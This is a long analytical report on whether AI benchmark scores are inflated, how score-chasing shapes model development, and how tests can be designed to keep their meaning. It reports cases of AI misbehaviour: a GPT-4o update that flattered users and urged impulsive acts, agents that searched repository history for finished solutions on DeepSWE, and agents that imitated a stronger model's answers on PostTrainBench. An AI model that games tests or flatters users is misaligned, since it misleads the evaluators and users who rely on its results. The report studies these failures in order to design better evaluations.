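Differences in release date could also produce part of the pattern. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the models' general factor scores. Newer models have had more preparation for popular tests, but they also have better designs and training data, so adjusting for release date removes real progress along with any score inflation.

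Zhu also examined whether GDPval and three other benchmarks of professional or agent work measure anything that other benchmarks don't. A model's average on the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in its scores on these four, and a more detailed summary predicted 81%. The work-based benchmarks therefore rank models much as general tests do. Zhu couldn't use this data to test whether any of them predicts results at work, because every score came from the same leaderboard.

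The equal-practice experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt supports the deep explanation. If unequal preparation had created the agreement between benchmarks, giving every model the same practice should have weakened that agreement. Instead, the practice made the rankings agree more closely. Although the models were small by today's standards, this is good evidence that a common ability explains much of the agreement.

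### Results without an answer key

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

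Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes do by searching through many cases.

These results show that the models' progress in mathematics can't have come mostly from memorising answers or getting used to a test format. Companies had reported steep gains on mathematics benchmarks, and the models then produced proofs that mathematicians had wanted for decades, so rising scores in this field went along with valuable work.

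The count leaves out failed attempts, though, so it is closer to pass@k with a very large *k* than to pass@1. Failed attempts are relatively easy to weed out in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. A model that solves a famous problem once in a thousand attempts could therefore be extremely valuable to mathematicians. A similar success rate would be useless to an architect's client, who has no such check and may have to inspect every drawing.

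Forecasting contests also rule out leaked answers, because forecasters submit their predictions before the events happen. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Luck may have helped the winners, as it does in any large field.

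Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) gives a steadier comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

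## Whether chasing scores changes what developers build

Models can become more useful as their scores rise and still be less useful than the models developers would have built without chasing scores. The argument that this is happening has three premises:

1. Developers choose what to train partly by its effect on public benchmark scores.
2. Effort and computing are limited, so work on those scores displaces other work.
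3. The displaced work would have been worth more to users.

If all three are true, chasing scores distorts development.

### How far public scores guide training

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, made a well-known version of the argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They discussed why models do so well on hard tests yet make basic mistakes in use. Sutskever described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

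Sutskever said that developers have few choices to make about pre-training data because they use all they can get, but in reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to create. He has heard that every company has teams that produce these tasks. The teams want good results at launch, and he thinks this leads them to inadvertently "take inspiration from the evals".

Sutskever offered this as a possible explanation, and it holds only if models also generalise poorly. If practice on benchmark-like tasks made a model better at everything, training on such tasks would do little harm. His knowledge of other companies is second-hand, but what he says fits Lambert's account of labs' priority tests.

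Developers rarely describe these choices, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Its staff test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one candidate model. They run the candidate through tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, which the company treats as "a proxy for how useful our model is". Experts also try the model by hand, and a small number of users get it before everyone else. Test scores therefore help decide which model people receive, though OpenAI doesn't say how many of the tests are public.

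Companies have an obvious motive to care about public benchmarks. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (December 2025), argues that AI companies use benchmarks as marketing tools to raise their valuations, which don't fall when "obscure academics" question the scores. Heiner explains that weak benchmarks keep their influence because an enormous number of people need help choosing a model. Few have the time or expertise to examine a benchmark's methods, so they rely on whichever leaderboard is popular. He adds that marketing pressure and office politics can keep a team raising a score after people have stopped preferring the results.

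These are plausible accounts of incentives, but neither man measured how often companies act on them. Heiner's employer also sells human-made training data, so it benefits if developers distrust cheap automatic tests. Launch announcements are only slightly better evidence. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) introduces Google's model with a score of 87% on ERQA, a benchmark of physical and spatial reasoning. Most of the post then demonstrates practical uses, such as teaching a four-legged robot to open a pedal bin. An announcement shows how a company markets a model, but the company may have trained it with different aims.

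### Private measures and rival products

Developers also have measures that they don't compete on in public. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how well its coding agents do on research tasks inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
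|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The estimated rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A company can see from such figures a weakness that a single public score would hide. Its own staff are also worse off if a model only appears to be good.

Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google attributed the higher score to more computing and organisational investment.

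Private measures are a check on public scores, but the published reports don't show how much these measures influence training. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research by AI. Discussing the same question in an earlier report, from September, OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, but it doesn't say which measures they consult.

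A private measure can have the same faults as a public one. An internal index of tests that resemble public benchmarks would reward much the same training. OpenAI's research tasks are real work for AI researchers, but if the company chose its training by those tasks alone, it might neglect things that teachers or accountants need.

Competition between products can shape what developers build more than benchmark scores do. A DeepMind employee who worked on training told Axios (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026) that Google hadn't prioritised coding agents because it was racing to defend its search business from ChatGPT. Coding benchmarks were already prominent, so a company that cared only about public scores would probably have prioritised coding agents. Google later changed course. Co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in a memo to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic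 execution", according to a report by The Information cited by Turing Post. He could have meant poor benchmark results, but losing customers to better coding tools would be reason enough for the change.

There is therefore good evidence that public scores influence training, but little evidence that they are the main influence. They could distort development without being the main influence, although the size of any distortion would depend on how strong their influence is.

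### What work on scores displaces

Good tasks are expensive, whether a company uses them to test a model or to train it. Heiner estimates the cost of a coding benchmark with 1,000 tasks, each taking an engineer 60 hours. If engineers cost $500,000 for 2,000 hours a year, then

1,000 × 60 × $250 = $15 million.

In this hypothetical example, replacing a third of the tasks each year would cost another $5 million. Training tasks of the same quality would cost about as much to write. An engineer who spends 60 hours on a task modelled on a benchmark can't spend those hours on one based on a customer's complaint.

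Computing power is also scarce, even at the richest companies. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, from August 2026, describes Google's model developers and cloud business as having fought "desperately" for it. SemiAnalysis also wrongly predicted that Google had no chance of returning to the frontier soon, but it is easier to observe a computing shortage than to forecast a company's prospects.

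Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, suggests a reason why benchmark work might win the competition for limited resources. Raising a score is expensive, but developers know how to do it, while "knowing what to hill-climb is hard" (hill-climbing means improving a score step by step). A manager can easily approve a project that should add five points to a known test. A project to give the model better judgement has no agreed measure of success, so the manager can't tell whether it is working. Score-chasing could therefore crowd out other work even at a company that didn't care about marketing.

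The objection is that benchmark work doesn't displace other work one for one. Some of it also improves other abilities, though in the experiments that matched training text to benchmarks, narrow targets did this less than broad ones. If Reiter is right that good scores raise a company's valuation, the company can also use the extra investment to hire people and buy computing for other projects.

Shared benchmarks can also save researchers work. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives the example of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images used in more than 15,000 papers. For years, researchers tried new model designs on CIFAR-10 and moved the promising ones to the larger ImageNet. Models mostly ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, so testing on CIFAR-10 first helped researchers avoid expensive ImageNet experiments on weak designs.

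Sutskever illustrated the drawback of narrow practice with an example of two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second student will have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

The comparison between the two students is misleading because the second is more talented. Sutskever acknowledged this when Patel asked what that student had been doing before the 100 hours, replying that such people have "it". The second student's better career doesn't show that the extra 9,900 hours harmed the first. To find out, we would have to know what the first student would have done with that time. Likewise, to know whether a kind of training harmed a model, we would need to see the same model trained in two ways.

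Patel suggested that developers either keep the programming contests and add tasks that require good judgement about a real project, or look for training methods whose benefits carry over to more kinds of tasks. The first option would reduce the displacement without giving up the scores, if someone can write and grade the added tasks.

### Whether the other work was worth more

Developers chasing scores appear to have neglected some useful work. Models that repeat old bugs waste users' time, and scoring only accuracy gives developers a reason to let models guess. But users also value much of what benchmarks reward. Competition mathematics looked like a narrow target in 2025, before models began solving famous open problems. If critics had persuaded developers to work on something else, the models might have been less valuable.

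Customer choice should limit the harm from chasing scores, because customers can leave a company whose models disappoint them. Axios reported that in July 2026 none of Google's Gemini models was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Gemini 3 had led on nineteen benchmarks when it came out, so good scores hadn't guaranteed lasting use. OpenRouter covers only a small and unusual part of the market, and its users also respond to price and to newer models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that as the gap between the top models shrinks, companies compete more on cost, reliability and usefulness in real work.

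But customers can only choose among the models on sale. If one company neglects reliability, customers can buy from another. But if every company neglects it because no popular test measures it, customers have no better option, and their purchases won't show what they are missing.

Hardt argues more broadly that competition on benchmarks has been the main way machine learning advances. He grants that it narrows research and gives large technology companies an advantage. But he points to the field's results, which should have been weaker if it had chased the wrong targets for decades. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes how benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions and came to coordinate research programmes around shared problems. Without shared targets, researchers would have been freer to follow their own ideas but would have found it harder to tell which ones worked.

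In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) accept that benchmark-driven research has worked, but ask what was lost. They borrow the biological term "exaptation", which describes a trait that evolves for one purpose and later serves another. For example, bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can also find unexpected uses, but only if someone keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this harder, because a new method has to compete with methods that people have spent years tuning.

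Their main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a rival method called the support vector machine did better on the benchmarks of the time, and researchers turned to it. LSTM, a neural network design published in 1997, attracted little notice for about a decade but later powered widely used voice assistants.

The example is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it first appears. Neural networks did worse in 2000 partly because researchers lacked the data and fast graphics chips to train large ones. More attention might not have made them competitive much sooner, and Lotfi and colleagues call the shift away from them "locally rational". A benchmark, ImageNet, later brought the field back to neural networks.

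Lotfi and colleagues admit that all their examples eventually succeeded, so they can't show what the field lost for good. They compare the problem to conservation, where nobody knows which extinct species would have proved essential, but most people accept that losing variety is a risk. They also cite a study by Klinger and others that found the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing. They don't blame benchmarks alone, since computing costs and the success of a few methods would also narrow the field.

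This is a good reason to fund some research that benchmarks can't measure, but it isn't evidence that today's products are worse than they could have been. The same reasoning supports some benchmark work, because skills that developers trained for a test can also have unexpected uses, as happened in mathematics. Lotfi and colleagues are more convincing about safety and interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs). People disagree about what success would mean there, so a popular score could lead everyone to adopt the first easily measured definition.

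### When OpenAI trained on users' approval

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows that users' approval can also be a bad target, although critics of benchmarks often say that developers should listen to users instead.

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe or helpful, and their weights shape the model. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

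OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But its test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. It released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

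A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer before they find out whether the advice was any good. In its first statement about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, as reposted by a user on OpenAI's forum). The special version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in LMArena that month also appealed to people making quick comparisons.

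The update combined several changes, including some to memory and to how current the model's information was, so the case doesn't show the effect of user feedback alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The case doesn't favour benchmarks either, because OpenAI's own tests also didn't detect the problem.

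OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and giving expert judgement more weight. It promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good. This makes sense if every measure misses something, although experts have their own tastes and can't try everything hundreds of millions of people will ask.

### Comparing models that nobody built

The GPT-4o case also shows how hard it is to decide whether other work would have been "worth more to users". OpenAI had both versions of the model and let real people try them, and it still picked the wrong one. For most of the work that benchmarks may have displaced, there isn't even a second model to try. The cost of chasing scores is

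value of the best model the developer could have built − value of the model it did build,

with the same resources in both cases. Nobody can observe the first value.

Hours saved would be a better unit of value than benchmark points, because ten points on one test may take far more progress than ten on another. Suppose a team raises a mathematics score and saves customers 20,000 hours a year. The same team could have tried to stop the model from reintroducing old bugs, which would have saved 50,000 hours a year if it had worked. If success was certain, choosing the score saved customers 30,000 fewer hours a year. If the chance of success was 50%, it saved 5,000 fewer on average. At 30%, the bug project would have saved only 15,000 hours on average, so the team was right to choose mathematics. Outsiders usually don't know the savings or the chance of success.

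A controlled experiment would come closest to an answer. A developer could take two copies of the same base model and give them equal amounts of further training, one on tasks modelled on public benchmarks and the other on tasks taken from customers' work. Customers would then use both for several weeks without knowing which was which, and the developer would compare how much they got done with each. The Apple researchers who matched training text to benchmarks did something similar in pre-training, but they judged the results by other benchmarks. The experiment would be expensive with leading models, and it would compare only two of the many ways to train them.

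Researchers could also look at what happens when a new benchmark becomes popular. Suppose it tests repairs to Python code, and a private test covers repairs in a language that public benchmarks ignore. If scores in the two languages had been rising equally fast, and then Python gained 20 points while the other language gained 12, the benchmark might have caused the extra 8. But benchmark makers often choose abilities that companies already plan to improve, which would produce the same pattern. Even if the benchmark did redirect effort, that might not be a distortion, since customers may need Python more.

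Companies' own records could help show whether chasing scores makes models less useful. Developers save many versions of a model and release few of them, so an outside researcher could have people work with both the released version and a rejected one with lower public scores. If people regularly did better work with the rejected versions, that would be strong evidence of distortion. Boogu-Image's developers released the version with the lower score, but one case doesn't show what most companies do. Even complete records would leave out training methods that nobody tried.

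## How to design tests that keep their meaning

Companies will keep trying to raise their benchmark scores as long as customers and investors care about the results. Benchmark makers can make scores harder to inflate, but no single design prevents every kind of inflation, and most designs make a test more expensive or harder for outsiders to check.

### Private tests

The simplest protection against leaked answers is not to publish the test. In May 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard, which ranks speech recognition models, added about 30 hours of private English recordings from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI. According to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), developers report their results on the public recordings, and the leaderboard's staff then verify them and run the private test themselves.

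They publish averages for scripted and conversational speech, and for American and other accents, but no scores for the 11 individual sets of recordings. So a developer can't find out that a model does badly on, say, DataoceanAI's British conversations and then collect training data to match.

Models can't memorise transcripts they have never seen, but developers can still train them on similar recordings, including data bought from the two companies that supplied the test recordings. Hugging Face asked both companies not to give the test recordings to clients. It concedes that other data from the same supplier could help a model, and it limits this advantage by giving the two suppliers equal weight in the average error rate on the private tests. A model that cuts its error rate by 2 points on Appen's recordings alone lowers that average by only 1 point.

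Wei Chu, a speech researcher, raised this conflict of interest in a comment on the announcement. Hugging Face replied that the default ranking still uses only the public recordings. This stops the suppliers' customers from gaining an unfair advantage in the main ranking, but leaves it open to the benchmaxxing that the private data was meant to counter. Appen (2026) promotes the private recordings as "a cleaner signal on real-world performance", but readers have to switch them on to see how they change the ranking.

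Real-SWE, a coding benchmark from September 2026, uses private code that its maker licensed from companies. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes one task in which a billing system has stopped charging tax. The model has to apply each business's tax settings, leave exempt customers untaxed, and still issue the invoice if the tax service rejects an address. It has to work out many of the details from the company's code and connected services.

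Four of the models on Real-SWE also have company-reported scores from the same month on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark:

| Model | DeepSWE | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | 31.2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 38.8% |

The first and last models on DeepSWE swap places on Real-SWE. We would expect this if some companies had prepared more than others for DeepSWE, but it is weak evidence that they did. The DeepSWE scores come from different set-ups, and Real-SWE has only ten tasks, which each model attempted eight times. If a model either always solves a task or always fails it, the standard error of Fable's score is about 15 points. Even if all ten tasks were equally hard, it would be about 5 points.

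A private test also becomes less private with use. To test a commercial model, the tester normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers and rely on the developer's promise not to train on them.

### New tasks and how long they stay new

A benchmark maker can also publish tasks that didn't exist when the models were trained. The data company Datacurve did this in May 2026 with DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks cover 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) says that many of the people who wrote the tasks maintain or regularly contribute to the projects they drew on. Epoch AI notes that the solutions never became part of the projects' official code, so a model can't learn them from later versions, as it can with SWE-bench.

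The instructions average about 2,200 characters, roughly half the length of SWE-bench Pro's, but the reference solutions are about five times as long. The tests check what the program does, not what its internal functions are called, so they would accept a working repair like the one that SWE-bench Verified's Pylint test rejected for using a different name.

Even a new task can give the model access to its solution. Shi reports that in the runs Datacurve examined, Claude Opus 4.6 searched the project's change history for the finished solution 25% of the time, and Opus 4.7 18% of the time. Version 1.1 of DeepSWE removes all history except the starting point and grades the code in a separate environment, where the model can't interfere with the tests. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the scores and ranking stayed close to the first version's.

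DeepSWE's main weakness is that its tasks won't stay new. The public files on Harbor, a framework for running agent tests, include the tests and reference solutions, so later models can train on them. The lower scores on MaxxBench, the altered version of DeepSWE, may be an early sign of this.

A new test can also be irrelevant to the work a model will be used for. In *Bad benchmarks and evals*, the programmer Luu compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE task by task. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks, Opus did better on 22, and they tied on 34. Luck is very unlikely to produce so large a difference. But only about one of the 113 tasks resembled anything Luu had worked on in the past year, so the result was useless for choosing a model for that work. Shi acknowledges that DeepSWE has too few tasks about locating bugs or reorganising existing code, which take up much of programmers' time.

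Some benchmarks add new tasks regularly. LiveCodeBench records the date of each programming problem, so a tester can use only problems from after a model's training data ends. SWE-bench-Live collects recent bug reports in the style of SWE-bench. Models do far worse on it than on the original, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, which describes this as a sign that the original tasks may have leaked into training data. The newer bugs could also be harder. Any refreshed test has this problem, because scores from March and September come from different questions. Testers can keep some tasks in both editions to measure the change in difficulty, but by the second edition those tasks are older and more likely to have leaked.

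### Showing developers less

Developers can fit a model to a private test without seeing any questions if they get an exact score for every version they submit. In 2015 Blum and Hardt proposed an algorithm, the Ladder, that limits what they learn. The leaderboard's operator chooses a step size, such as 1 point, and shows each contestant only a best score so far. For each new submission, the software follows these steps:

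1. Calculate the score on the hidden questions without showing it.
2. Compare it with the contestant's displayed best score.
3. If it is higher by more than one step, round it to the nearest step and display it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, display the old best score again.

Suppose the displayed score is 80. A version that scores 80.7 changes nothing, while a version that scores 81.4 raises the display to 81.

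The Ladder stops contestants from raising their scores by combining random guesses by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 500 yes-or-no questions, that attack would score about 87% after 1,000 submissions. With the Ladder and a step of 2 points, the displayed score would change only a few times in 100 submissions, and the contestant would learn almost nothing from the rest.

Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the displayed best score grows at most in proportion to

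(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions. On a 500-question test, going from 100 to 1,000 submissions raises this limit by only about 7%.

The Ladder hides real improvements smaller than one step, which developers often need to see to guide their work. Its protection also weakens if a company submits through several accounts, because each new account gets a fresh score. It doesn't help against leaked answers or practice on similar questions, since it limits only what developers learn from the scores.

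### Equal preparation

A tester can correct for differences in practice by training every model on the same practice questions before the test. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, this removed newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K. It doesn't remove the advantage of leaked answers, because a model that has memorised them can still reproduce them afterwards.

This design is expensive because the tester has to train a separate version of every model for every benchmark. It also requires access that companies rarely give to their best models. With closed models, a tester can at least give each model the same worked examples and try the same number of prompts for each on separate practice tasks. This reduces differences in how familiar the models are with the format, but it can't cancel out the advantage of months of extra training.

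The result helps researchers who are comparing training methods, but someone who will use a model as sold should test it as sold.

### Changing what earns points

Deducting points for wrong answers removes the reward for guessing, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. On Artificial Analysis' factual questions, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. If each wrong answer costs *λ* points, the two models tie when

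68 − 22λ = 59 − 5λ

which gives λ ≈ 0.53. Fable is the better choice for a user who loses less than about half as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. Otherwise, Gemini is better. A benchmark that reported right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would let readers make this calculation for themselves. Penalties are harder to apply to tasks such as writing code, where a model almost always submits something.

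Human reviewers can catch work that passes automatic tests but isn't good enough to use, as METR's maintainers did with code for SWE-bench tasks. Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark reduces the reviewing work by having maintainers write down their standards once. Review doesn't detect memorisation, though, because a fix copied from memory can be excellent code.

Written standards can also be arbitrary. Senior SWE-Bench, another coding benchmark, requires a "tasteful" solution to be less than twice as long as the reference. Luu found a 121-line solution that passed against a 61-line reference, so one more line would have made it fail. In another task, a solution from Claude Opus 4.7 failed on taste even though, as far as Luu could tell, it did exactly the same thing as the reference, with the code spread over more lines. Developers could respond to rules like these by training models to write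 compressed code.

Reviewers also disagree, so testers need to adjust for these disagreements, as METR (2026) did. METR advises people who forecast AI progress to treat benchmarks as "one piece of evidence" rather than as decisive.

### What a saturation study found about private tests

A large study published in February 2026 appears to show that private tests offer little protection. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation, which they define as the loss of a benchmark's ability to separate the top models. They compared the best score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. For a test of *n* questions, their index is

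SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The index is near 1 when the top five scores are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are far apart. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high saturation, and 14 of these had an index of at least 0.9. About 43% of benchmarks from the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant.

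The number of benchmarks classed as saturated depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. On a 500-question test where the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 76%, the index is 0.90 (very high saturation) with √n but 0.10 (low saturation) with *n*. When the researchers switched to *n*, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed much less.

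The researchers found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks became saturated half as often as public ones, we would expect about one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and a sample this small can't reliably detect that difference.

A test can saturate without its scores being inflated. If models really master a skill, their scores will bunch together near the top of a private test too. The index would also count a test as saturated if five models all scored about 40%. A private test can therefore prevent leakage completely and still stop separating the best models. The study is a good reason not to expect private tests to last forever, but it isn't evidence that they fail to keep answers out of training data.

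Akhtar and colleagues also recommend larger tests, because these were less saturated. Part of this result is guaranteed because the formula includes *n*, but the advice is still sound, since a larger sample separates close models better. Benchmarks written by experts also held up better than others of similar age. The researchers want benchmark makers to publish margins of error and decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test.

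### Secrecy or outside scrutiny

Keeping a test private makes its mistakes harder to find. DeepSWE is public, so Kim (2026, *Auditing DeepSWE*) could check whether each reference solution passed its own tests. The check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. Four of the 113 solutions failed, for reasons Kim couldn't determine. All 113 had failed in the first attempt because a program was missing from Kim's machine.

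Four bad tasks can matter when models have similar scores. A model that solves 80 of the 113 tasks scores 70.8%. If it failed all four bad tasks, removing them raises its score to 73.4%. Outsiders can't run the same check on the private benchmarks of Specific Labs and Cognition.

The software researcher Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score should come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. The record should also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is more reliable than the rest. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, such as "Expert-SWE", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without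 describing the tasks.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro but didn't publish which tasks were broken, so nobody else can calculate scores on the sound ones. OpenAI reports that an automated check flagged 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken and human reviewers identified 249 (34.1%). The company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after five months.

By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have memorized the expected solutions, but OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if their tests were too weak, and a model could pass those with incomplete work. A list of the broken tasks would help distinguish between these explanations.

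Audits also need the models' actual answers. SWE-bench (2025) describes a script, one day's work, that searches leaderboard entries for exact copies of the reference solutions. Launch announcements rarely contain enough information for outside checks, as Marie complains. An audit trail would make such problems visible, but it wouldn't correct the score or help buyers who look only at the headline number.

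Test designers can compromise by publishing a sample of the cases. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of professional work in law, medicine, consulting and investment banking. The researchers keep 400 cases private and publish another 100, along with the software that runs the test. Outsiders can check the published cases for unclear instructions or bad grading, but they have to trust that the private ones are similar.

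The two sets can also help detect leakage later. The ten models the researchers tested on both sets scored an average of 6 points lower on the public cases. The public cases were probably a little harder, since leakage would have raised the scores on them. If future models do as well on the public cases as on the private ones, the public cases may have entered their training data. This comparison works better for a group of models than for a single one, because individual models' gaps already ranged from 12 points lower on the public cases to 1 point higher.

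### Who pays for the test and who sees it

A private test gives an unfair advantage if one developer can see it. This was the issue in the dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI made with initially undisclosed funding from OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model, compared with about 2% for earlier models. In January 2025 Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this.

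Epoch AI said it should have been more open and promised not to give OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. That score didn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because OpenAI's announced result came from a different version of o3 that used more computing power.

The original suspicion matters much less now that models have become so good at mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the revised version of FrontierMath's hardest level. If the company had never seen a quarter of those problems, the model would have solved at least 92% of that quarter, even if all its misses were there. Epoch AI now also runs *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved problems whose answers no funder can obtain in advance.

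Some benchmark makers in other fields still have a conflict of interest. Datacurve and Appen sell training data, and Cognition sells a coding agent that competes with other companies' products. Their benchmarks can still be sound, and such companies have the staff and money to write good tasks. But readers should be able to find out who paid for a test, which developers have seen its questions or answers, and whether a written contract forbids training on them. Benchmark makers can publish this without revealing any questions.

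### Testing the benchmark before release

Benchmark makers often aim for the lowest possible scores at launch to show that a test is hard. Shashwat Goel, who blogs as shash42, argues that they should instead ask what will happen to the benchmark once people train for it. Developers will eventually find the easiest way to raise the score, and in Goel's view that is what the benchmark really measures.

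Filtering questions to get a low launch score can create false progress. Suppose a benchmark maker gives a model 1,000 questions and keeps only the 300 it gets wrong, so that the model's score is 0%. If the model had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, its mistakes were random, and it would score about 70% on the same 300 questions in a second run. A new model that was no better would appear to have gained about 70 points. In practice, some questions are harder than others, so the effect is smaller, but scores will still tend to rise without any improvement in the models.

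Goel suggests that test makers imagine a model trained on similar examples until it scores 90%, and ask what it still couldn't do. They can also run experiments to look for shortcuts. Goel and colleagues trained a simple program to answer multiple-choice questions from the answer options alone. At least half of the questions in MMMU Pro, which is supposed to test understanding of images, could be answered without the image. Makers who find such questions before release can rewrite or remove them.

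In PostTrainBench, a test of automated AI research, an AI agent has ten hours and one graphics chip to improve a small language model. Goel points out that the most promising strategy is to find a stronger model's written answers online and train the small model to imitate them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, the top two models when Goel wrote, did this in most runs. A company that already has the strongest model has nothing stronger to imitate, so a high score may be weak evidence that an agent could improve that company's model.

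A benchmark maker could put a number on this by training a small model for the benchmark and then giving it a separate test of the target ability:

transfer ratio = gain on the separate test / gain on the benchmark

If training raises the benchmark score by 30 points and the separate score by 6, the ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.2, and most of the gain is specific to the benchmark. If the ratio is close to 1, training for the benchmark mostly builds the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

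This is a better standard than a low launch score, because a popular benchmark will be under this kind of pressure for most of the time it is in use. Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last, since large companies can try far more strategies than the benchmark's makers can, and a small model may miss shortcuts that a large one finds. Goel also wants makers to publish their data and the models' recorded work so that others can look for faults, which conflicts with keeping a test private. Makers could get some of the benefit by letting a few outside experts attack the test before release.

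### Which designs help with which problems

The table summarises how each design handles the main sources of score inflation. "Weak grading" includes rewarding guesses and incorrect work that passes the tests.

| Design | Leaked answers | Practice on similar tasks | Lucky selection | Favourable set-up | Weak grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Prevents, while they stay private | No effect | Reduces, if developers see few scores | No effect | No effect |
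| New or refreshed tasks | Prevents at first | No effect | Removes, for models chosen earlier | No effect | No effect |
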